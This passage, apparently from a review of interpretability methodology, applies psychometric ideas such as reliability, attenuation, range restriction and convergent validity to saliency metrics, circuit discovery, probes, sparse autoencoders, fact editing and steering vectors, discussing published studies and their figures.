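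$$\rho_X = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The word "true" is a little misleading, because $T$ is only the stable part of the score, whether or not that part reflects the construct.

To measure a test's reliability on a network with fixed weights, a researcher has to vary something that should not affect the result, such as the sample of prompts or the random seed for training a probe. Repeating the same test is useless, because the network computes the same activations from the same prompt every time. Each choice of what to vary gives a different measure of reliability.

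Unreliable scores also hide agreement between methods. Suppose two methods each rate the same 100 attention heads for how much they contribute to a behavior. If the errors of one method have nothing to do with the errors of the other, they widen the spread of each set of ratings without making the two sets vary together any more than before. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the correlation between the true scores:

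$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

If two methods' true scores correlated at 0.80 and their ratings had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratings would correlate at $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44$. Much of the disagreement would be noise, but someone who saw only the 0.44 might conclude that the methods measure mostly different things. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly, the ratings would correlate at only about 0.55.

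If the noise comes from the choice of prompts, averaging over more of them increases reliability. According to the Spearman-Brown formula from psychology, multiplying the number of prompts by $n$ raises a reliability of $\rho$ to $n\rho / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$. In the example, four times as many prompts would raise the reliabilities to 0.86 and 0.80 and the observed correlation to 0.66.

Running the attenuation formula backwards to recover the 0.80 requires good estimates of both reliabilities and assumes that the errors are independent. Two methods that use the same prompts may share errors, which would raise the observed correlation (one form of method variance). A weak correlation between two noisy methods is therefore ambiguous, and researchers can't assume that the methods would agree if measured without noise.

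### An early test on image classifiers

One early use of psychometric reliability in interpretability concerned saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. Different saliency methods produce different maps for the same image, so researchers devised metrics to score the maps. A common metric deletes pixels in order of their supposed relevance, starting with the highest, and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly.

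Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated the network as the test-taker, the saliency methods as a battery of tests, and each image as a rater who administers the battery. They left out test-retest reliability because the network and the methods were deterministic. Their network classified small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with 86 percent accuracy. They compared four saliency methods on 10,000 test images and added an edge detector, which produces similar-looking maps without using the network.

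A reliable metric should rank the methods in roughly the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Part of that came from the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than those of the real methods, and without it the highest value was 0.37. A second metric, which correlates each pixel's supposed relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone, never exceeded 0.18.

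An average over 10,000 images can be useful even when agreement between images is low, because different methods may suit different images. The averages here were very precise, but they contradicted each other. When deletion started with the most relevant pixels and replaced them with the dataset's mean color, gradient-times-input ranked first. When deletion started with the least relevant pixels, where a good map should make confidence fall slowly, the same method ranked last, and the edge detector, whose maps do not depend on the network, was among the two best. The averages were too precise for sampling noise to explain this reversal, so the two versions of the metric were measuring different things.

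Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and presented their results as proof that such metrics can fail, without claiming that they always do. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later reused two of their reliability tests.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Localization has similar trouble. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. It consists of edges, each of which carries the output of one component into another. To score an edge $e$ on an input $x$, researchers prepare a corrupted input $x'$, for instance one with a different name in it, and compute

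$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $M_e(x')$ is the edge's activity when the network runs on $x'$, and $Y$ measures the output, for example by how much higher the network scores the right answer than the wrong one. The researchers average the scores over a dataset and use the averages to select the circuit's edges. Computing the scores exactly takes two runs of the network for each edge and each input, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so most researchers approximate them by multiplying the change in activity by a gradient.

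*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the scores and circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: working out who receives something in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. For each, they resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 new datasets and repeated the whole search on every one. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

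In GPT-2 small, even the exact scores for an edge's effect varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Under the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The average overlap between circuits was as follows.

| Model | Who receives it | Verb agreement | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
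| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight results reaches 0.8, and its circuit has a single edge.

These numbers are not reliability coefficients, so they can't go into the attenuation formula. They also look worse than they are, for two reasons. In small circuits, a few mismatched edges lower the Jaccard index sharply, so two seven-edge circuits that share five edges score only 0.56. Chance overlap is also close to zero, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would hardly ever have one in common. Across 330 circuits for the later-year task, found with varying settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and the most frequent one was in 91.5 percent of the circuits. The search therefore does find something about the network, but the results undermine the practice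 of publishing one circuit from one dataset as *the* circuit.

Oddly, circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (average overlap 0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than across resamples of the old examples (0.56). Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the circuits from new datasets also reproduced the models' answers far better. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the recipient task, the circuit disagreed with the full model on 22 percent of inputs, compared with 69 percent under resampling. The two sets of runs may therefore differ in more than their prompts.

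The choice of method mattered as much as the data. On the later-year task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the circuit search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One of the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven, yet in six of the seven configurations, the circuit disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 percent of inputs. A researcher who checked only the reliability of the disagreement rate would have missed how much the circuits differed.

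Variation between inputs also needn't be measurement error in the everyday sense, because an edge may really matter for some prompts and not for others. In classical theory, $E$ includes both this variation and the noise from the gradient approximation, but the two need different remedies. Better approximations reduce the noise, whereas a real difference between prompts means narrowing the claim about which prompts the circuit explains. Méloux and colleagues could separate the two only in GPT-2 small, where computing exact scores was feasible.

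### Control tasks

A score can be perfectly reliable even if it does not depend on anything the network has learned. Probe scores are especially prone to this because probes are themselves trained. If the hidden states identify the current input word, a flexible enough probe can learn the task from the labels using no other information from the network.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELmo, a 2018 language model. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeping that tag fixed wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task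 minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have memorized most of its answers, even though the two were about equally accurate on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not improve selectivity.

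Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained context layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's own word vectors. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was almost the same on the untrained network (96.3 percent) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network leaves each word easy to identify, which is enough to guess most parts of speech. The trained layer makes the word harder to recover, so a probe that does well there must be using other information.

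Critics agree that probing needs a control but dispute the use of random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which is not true of the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the reverse. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

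High selectivity counts against the explanation that a probe has memorized its items. It doesn't show which property of the hidden states the probe detects or whether the network uses that property. For truth probes, selectivity may not be very informative even about memorization. If the test sentences concern cities absent from the training set, a probe can't have memorized those cities' labels. No probe can then predict their random control labels better than chance, so every probe that works at all will look selective.

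A control task is more useful when it tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

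### Untrained networks

Trained editing methods can be too flexible in the same way. Suppose a model completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana." A researcher might propose that the model records whether the giver was mentioned first or second and then outputs the other name. To test this, she replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the record with the same part from a sentence in which the giver was mentioned first. The model should now answer "Kristi." Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

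Researchers don't know in advance which part of the hidden state to swap, so they train an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that converts the hidden state $h$ into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should hold only the record. Researchers swap those and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Most studies require $\phi$ to be linear, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, does not.

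Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction, because some map will align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, provided that a few conditions hold. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Intuitively, the hidden state still contains the whole input, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute the answer itself and then set the hidden state to whatever makes the network output that answer.

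The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters random weights and trained non-linear maps on the task about names. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy even though the networks could not do the task. Linear maps, by contrast, approached perfect accuracy on the largest model only after it was fully trained, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

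If the trained and untrained networks both score perfectly, the test can't establish whether the trained one has the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Researchers can therefore catch some of this overfitting without an untrained network by testing on new names, though a map that passes might still succeed because of its own flexibility in some more general way.

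Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can't memorize any, but their features can score well even when the underlying network is untrained. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by having a language model describe what activates each feature, then checking whether a model can use the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. The AUROC curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, though the trained version scored visibly higher in small models. Scores fell to near chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network received no consistent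 information about words.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may be accurate, because a feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough information about its input for such features to survive. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but in randomized models the features stayed tied to one or a few words. Training therefore changes the features in a way that the usual score does not measure. The result may be specific to text, because in earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders extracted much more from trained models than from random ones.

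Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the method. They fixed an autoencoder's dictionary directions at random values, fixed the pattern of inputs that activates each feature, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, these constrained autoencoders scored 0.69 on a detection task and 0.73 on an editing task, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 on both. A good score on either task is therefore not enough to establish that the method has found the network's own features.

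That comparison is less damning for the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could rotate by up to 37 degrees. A direction that began at right angles to a real feature could end with a similarity of 0.6 to it, so calling it "random" somewhat overstates the handicap. In all three versions, the rest of the autoencoder also learned from a trained network, so the results don't show whether the scores depend on the network's training. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the right features are known. In the more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, though they reconstructed the data fairly well (71 percent of the variance).

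Randomizing the network and randomizing the method answer different questions, and a study that wants credit for both needs both. An editing method has a further control, in which researchers make the same edit at a randomly chosen location. In each case the finding is the gap between the score and its baseline, and this is where baselines and reliability meet. Suppose researchers compare several methods by the gap between their scores on trained and untrained networks. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and correlation $r$ across the methods, the reliability of the gap is

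$$\rho_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_1 + \rho_2) - r}{1 - r}$$

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes what the two scores have in common and keeps the noise of both. A ranking of methods by selectivity, or by their advantage over an untrained network, can therefore be much less stable than the scores used to calculate it.

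A truth probe would probably pass the untrained-network test easily. An untrained network has not learned which city lies in which country, and the results of text-only classifiers suggest that the wording of most truth datasets reveals little about which statements are true. But the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, which failed on negation, would probably pass too, because a network also has to learn the association between a city and its country.

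## Convergent validity between detection, localization and editing

A probe can beat an untrained-network baseline, and an edit can beat a random edit, even if the two involve unrelated mechanisms. If both capture the same mechanism, their results should be consistent. Editing a fact should work well at the layers where a localization method finds it, and the direction that best detects truth should have a definite relation to the direction that best changes whether the model treats a statement as true.

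Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they have little in common. Two probes trained on the same plain sentences about cities could agree only because they share a flaw. A probe and an edit have less in common, but researchers usually test both on one model, with one dataset, and assume that a concept lies along a single direction. Any of these shared choices can produce agreement by itself. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because sound methods can disagree for reasons such as measurement noise, which weakens the correlation between them.

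### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a localization method, to help choose which layers of GPT-J to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" to illustrate the method.

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
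3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the MLP outputs at one token and a few adjacent layers with the stored ones, and see how far the probability recovers.

A large recovery means that the restored activations, $v$, carry information about the fact. Let $s$ be the subject, $\tilde{s}$ the noised subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the true answer. Hase and colleagues scaled the recovery so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration:

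$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)}$$

They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase in the probability of the new, false answer $o'$ it achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o' \mid s, r) - p(o' \mid s, r)}{1 - p(o' \mid s, r)}$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues used the CounterFact dataset and the ROME editing method, both from Meng and colleagues. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. If tracing and editing converged, a fact would be easier to rewrite at layers where its tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most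 other layers. Across the layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Meng and colleagues found that tracing effects, averaged over many facts, are largest in the early-to-middle layers, where edits also work well. But these averages can match even when tracing and editing results disagree for individual facts. For many of the 652 facts, tracing effects are largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME rewrites nearly all the facts by editing layer 6.

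### Scores with no room to vary

Rewrite scores at layer 6 averaged 99 percent, which leaves hardly any variation for the tracing effect to explain. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range. Height probably predicts skill at basketball fairly well among adults in general and much less well among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall. If $r$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the fraction of its usual standard deviation that one variable keeps, the correlation in the restricted group is

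$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

By the standard formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.11 when one variable keeps a fifth of its spread. The formula assumes that the range was restricted by selecting cases. A ceiling compresses scores less regularly, but the effect is similar. Under the formula's assumptions, a restricted range pulls a correlation toward zero without reversing its sign, so it would not turn a positive relation into −0.13. That negative value is fragile, though, because the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006 with Meng and colleagues' original, unscaled measures, so zero is the safer reading.

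The ceiling also affects the figure of 0.947. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. The regression on edit layer had a typical error of 0.073, which implies an overall standard deviation of about 0.32 for the scores. They can only vary that much if the average at layer 28, the last layer, is close to zero. Edits presumably fail there because ROME writes at the subject's last token, and no later attention heads can carry the change to the token that produces the answer. The edit layer therefore predicts success mainly because edits at the last layer fail. The tracing effect explains about a fiftieth of the small share of variance that remains.

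Hase and colleagues also ran several fairer tests, using scores that have room to vary. They scored each edit on rephrased prompts and on neighboring subjects that it should not affect, and they tried other kinds of edit. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Edit and score | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing | Share of the remainder that tracing explains |
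|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, same prompt (ROME) | 0.947 | 0.948 | about 2% |
| New fact, rephrased prompts (ROME) | 0.279 | 0.303 | about 3% |
| New fact, neighboring subjects (ROME) | 0.011 | 0.015 | under 1% |
| New fact, average of the three (ROME) | 0.620 | 0.629 | about 2% |
| Erasing the old fact (ROME) | 0.857 | 0.858 | under 1% |
| Fact Forcing (ROME) | 0.422 | 0.425 | under 1% |
| Fact Forcing (fine-tuning of five layers) | 0.634 | 0.666 | about 9% |

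On rephrased prompts, the choice of layer leaves 72 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding the tracing effect explains only 2.4 points more. Even those points may not reflect agreement, since the regression gives the tracing effect a separate slope at each layer and some slopes may be negative. For the average of the three scores, the relation was somewhat negative at most layers. So restriction of range explains why the first comparison could hardly have found a relation, but not why the others found so little. The result also held for GPT2-XL, a second dataset, a localization method that sets activations to zero, and the 74 facts whose tracing effects are concentrated in a few layers.

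The exception is Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer when the subject is noised. This task has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explains about 9 percent of the remaining variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, and the relation is positive at many layers. A psychologist might accept that as modest convergence. However, Hase and colleagues ruled out the target answer and the direction of optimization as causes of the relation, which left the noised input. When two methods agree only if both receive the same unusual input, method variance is a likely explanation, and with ROME the agreement did not appear even then.

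Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact, not where an intervention best changes the answer, so these results do not refute it. Because every layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, though they find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Tracing also suggested editing at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there, although this comparison also rests on averages.

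The result is a bigger problem for the common reverse argument, which infers a location from a successful edit. Researchers often validate a localization by editing the component it identifies and checking that the behavior changes. ROME would have passed that check at eight of the nine layers. Success at layer 6 is therefore almost no evidence that layer 6 holds the fact, unless the same edit does worse elsewhere.

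### One concept, two directions

Localization and editing use different procedures, but detection and steering can use the same vector, and researchers often steer with a probe's direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the same vector is best for both.

They used two standard ways of finding a direction from labelled texts. The mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, is the average hidden state of the true texts minus the average for the false ones. The Fisher discriminant also takes account of how hidden states vary within each class, and gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, then

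$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

runs from something close to the discriminant, when $\lambda$ is small, to the mean difference, when $\lambda$ is large. Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions along this path and gave $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance within a class per dimension.

They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC and as a steering vector by how much it changed behavior. For truthfulness, they measured behavior as the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a question and the most likely false one. Stronger steering usually changes behavior more but also disturbs everything else, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences (0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept).

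In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, detection of both truthfulness and sentiment was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ changed the answer gap only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did.

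The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for editing it even when both methods work perfectly, so a mismatch is not necessarily a failure of convergence. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $(t + n,\ n)$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is noise from something irrelevant, such as sentence length.

- The best probe is $w = (1, -1)$. It subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers $t$ exactly.
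- True and false statements of every length differ only in the first number, so the mean difference points along $(1, 0)$. As a probe it is worse, because it leaves the noise in.
- Adding a multiple of $(1, 0)$ gives a false statement the hidden state of a true one of the same length. Adding a multiple of $(1, -1)$ also raises $t$, but it lowers the second number, so any later layer that uses sentence length computes with the wrong value.

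If side effects matter, $(1, 0)$ is the better direction for steering. The two vectors are related, however. Sadeghi and Becker use a result from brain imaging, that multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of the hidden states, $\Sigma_h$, gives back the mean difference:

$$\Sigma_h\, w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Delta\mu$$

In the example, $\Sigma_h$ maps $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. A probe describes how to read a concept off the hidden state, while the mean difference describes how the hidden state changes with the concept. Comparing the two vectors directly is therefore a bad test of convergence, and a low cosine similarity between them does not refute either one.

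Some evidence suggests that this explanation applies to real models. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes behavior, then the steering effect of any direction should depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard one can push at the fixed side effect. Sadeghi and Becker computed this prediction for all 14 directions, and it correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in each of the six combinations of model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In Gemma, the predicted effect for truthfulness at $\tau$ was 0.33 of the mean difference's effect, while the measured value was 0.64.

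The split between the two roles is robust within its scope. It persisted when the probe and the steering prompt used matching texts. It also persisted when steering rotated the hidden state instead of adding to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect. In a sweep over ten layers, the split appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer toward truth at all. In 55 of the 59 cases, the two sets of best directions did not overlap, although the rule for a split allowed them to. The 60 combinations are far from independent tests, because they reuse two datasets and three models and many of the layers are close together.

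Other findings depended on the set-up. For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words plus an added phrase. When the texts matched, the intermediate direction lost its advantage in Llama and Gemma and kept a smaller one in Qwen. The effect of the direction at $\tau$ fell from 76–100 percent to 22–54 percent of the mean difference's effect, so the mismatch had made a probe look like a better steering vector than it was. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, the probe and steering directions were barely distinct in Qwen and Gemma.

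A truthfulness probe's failure to steer does not show that it detected the wrong thing. Stronger evidence would be that the mean difference from the same texts also fails to move the answers, at a level of side effects where other directions succeed. Similarly, a steering vector's mediocre AUROC does not show that it works through some other concept. A researcher will find different vectors for detection and steering even with the same model, dataset and layer. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions by formula, so a probe trained in the usual way might find a different direction, and they tested truthfulness only on TruthfulQA.

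They also compared the two roles across models, carrying directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted between the models' hidden states on neutral text. A steering vector goes forward through the map, but a probe must go through the transpose of the reverse map because it scores hidden states rather than shifting them. Over 12 pairings, a carried probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A carried mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, less than the probe in 11 of the 12 pairings.

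This suggests that reading a concept works more similarly across models than changing it does, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 11 implies. Nine pairings were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The pairings share three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may have hurt steering. The target probes also had AUROCs near 1, where large differences in class separation produce small differences in score. On a scale without that compression, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent, more than the carried steering vectors in 9 of 12 pairings.

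### Do good detectors steer well?

Convergence can apply to methods as well as to locations and directions. If detection and steering scores both measure how well a method captures a model's concepts, methods that rank high on one should rank high on the other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

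For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote passages that involve it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples. In the detection task, each method had to distinguish new passages that involve the concept from passages that don't, including difficult ones that use a related word in another sense. In the steering task, the method had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any grade is low.

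Nine methods have scores on both tasks. The averages over the four layers are as follows, with ranks among the nine in brackets.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (3) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (8) |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (2) |
| Prompting | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (1) |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (5) |
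| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 (6) | 0.026 (9) |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 (7) | 0.127 (6) |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 (8) | 0.165 (4) |
| Main direction among positive examples | 0.652 (9) | 0.105 (7) |

The rank correlation between the detection and steering columns is 0.33. With only nine methods, a 95 percent interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, which is compatible with both no agreement and strong agreement. Prompting arguably does not belong in the comparison, since detection by prompting means asking a language model to rate the passage, while steering by prompting means writing an instruction. Without prompting, the correlation is 0.29. Ranks also exaggerate differences at the top of the detection column, where six methods score between 0.912 and 0.942 and the top three do not differ significantly.

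Most of the disagreement comes from two methods, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector. The correlation among the other seven is 0.75, but dropping outliers after seeing the results proves nothing. The probe is the more informative of the two. It detects concepts as well as the mean difference does but steers less than half as well, which is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding. The steering vector ranks last, which is odd for a method trained to steer. It was the only learned direction that Wu and colleagues did not constrain to unit length, so its score may partly reflect how they set the steering strength.

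The two autoencoder rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same autoencoder and differ only in the choice of feature. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples, instead of the one whose published label matches, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. ReFT-r1 is near the top of both columns, but its training objective combines the two tasks. Its success shows that one vector can do both reasonably well, but it is only weak evidence about whether detection and steering scores would agree for methods trained on only one task.

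Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a more favorable result for autoencoders. They treated each feature in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B as a detector and matched it against the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. After dropping rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Steering with these features scored close to the figure of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues report for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, on that model, but below prompting. Omitting the output-effect filter made only a modest difference, so a strong detection match was enough to find features that steer.

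The two results are compatible because the studies chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first, and the autoencoder may have had no suitable feature for many of them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of features and tags and kept the best, which discards any concept that no feature matches. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts than on Wu and colleagues', so their concepts were probably easier. But easier concepts can't be the whole explanation, since features from their pipeline also steered better than random features when both sets kept their original published labels. Detection and steering therefore agree to some extent across features, at least when a comparison includes features that detect a concept very well.

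### The same autoencoders on several metrics

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, held the general method constant and varied its design. They trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The metrics include reconstruction accuracy, which most earlier work had tried to maximize, as well as detection and editing tasks:

- In sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a concept such as a person's profession from one or a few features.
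- In RAVEL, an edit to the features has to change one fact and spare others, for instance by moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused profession with gender. Removing the few features most associated with gender should make it better at predicting profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features associated with one category and checks that the probe for that category suffers while the others do not.

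Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn a nested series of dictionaries from general to specific, had the best scores on both detection (sparse probing) and editing (RAVEL, SCR and TPP) when a typical number of features was active. This suggests some convergence, although several of these tasks use the same kinds of labelled concept, and the advantage on SCR disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Matryoshka ranked behind two other designs on reconstruction accuracy. ReLU, the oldest design, was the worst at reconstruction but had the best single-feature probing scores of all when it used an unusually large number of active features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly found that autoencoders with comparable effects on the model's prediction error differed markedly on RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

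Even closely related metrics can give different results. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) both measure how removing a few features affects a probe, but TPP favored autoencoders with more than 400 active features and SCR did not.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how closely metrics agree when ranking autoencoders. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed substantially in design or in the number of active features, and 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting. Restriction of range would produce the same drop even if the metrics measured related things. When the autoencoders are nearly alike, the true differences between them shrink while the noise stays the same size, so every score becomes less reliable and the correlations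 fall.

Chanin's other results support that reading. He trained each of the four variants three times from different random starts, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance would explain. On several others, including single-feature probing, a different variant won in each of the three rounds of training. The 0.44 is therefore the better estimate of how far the metrics converge, though a ranking of only four autoencoders is weak evidence for any correlation.

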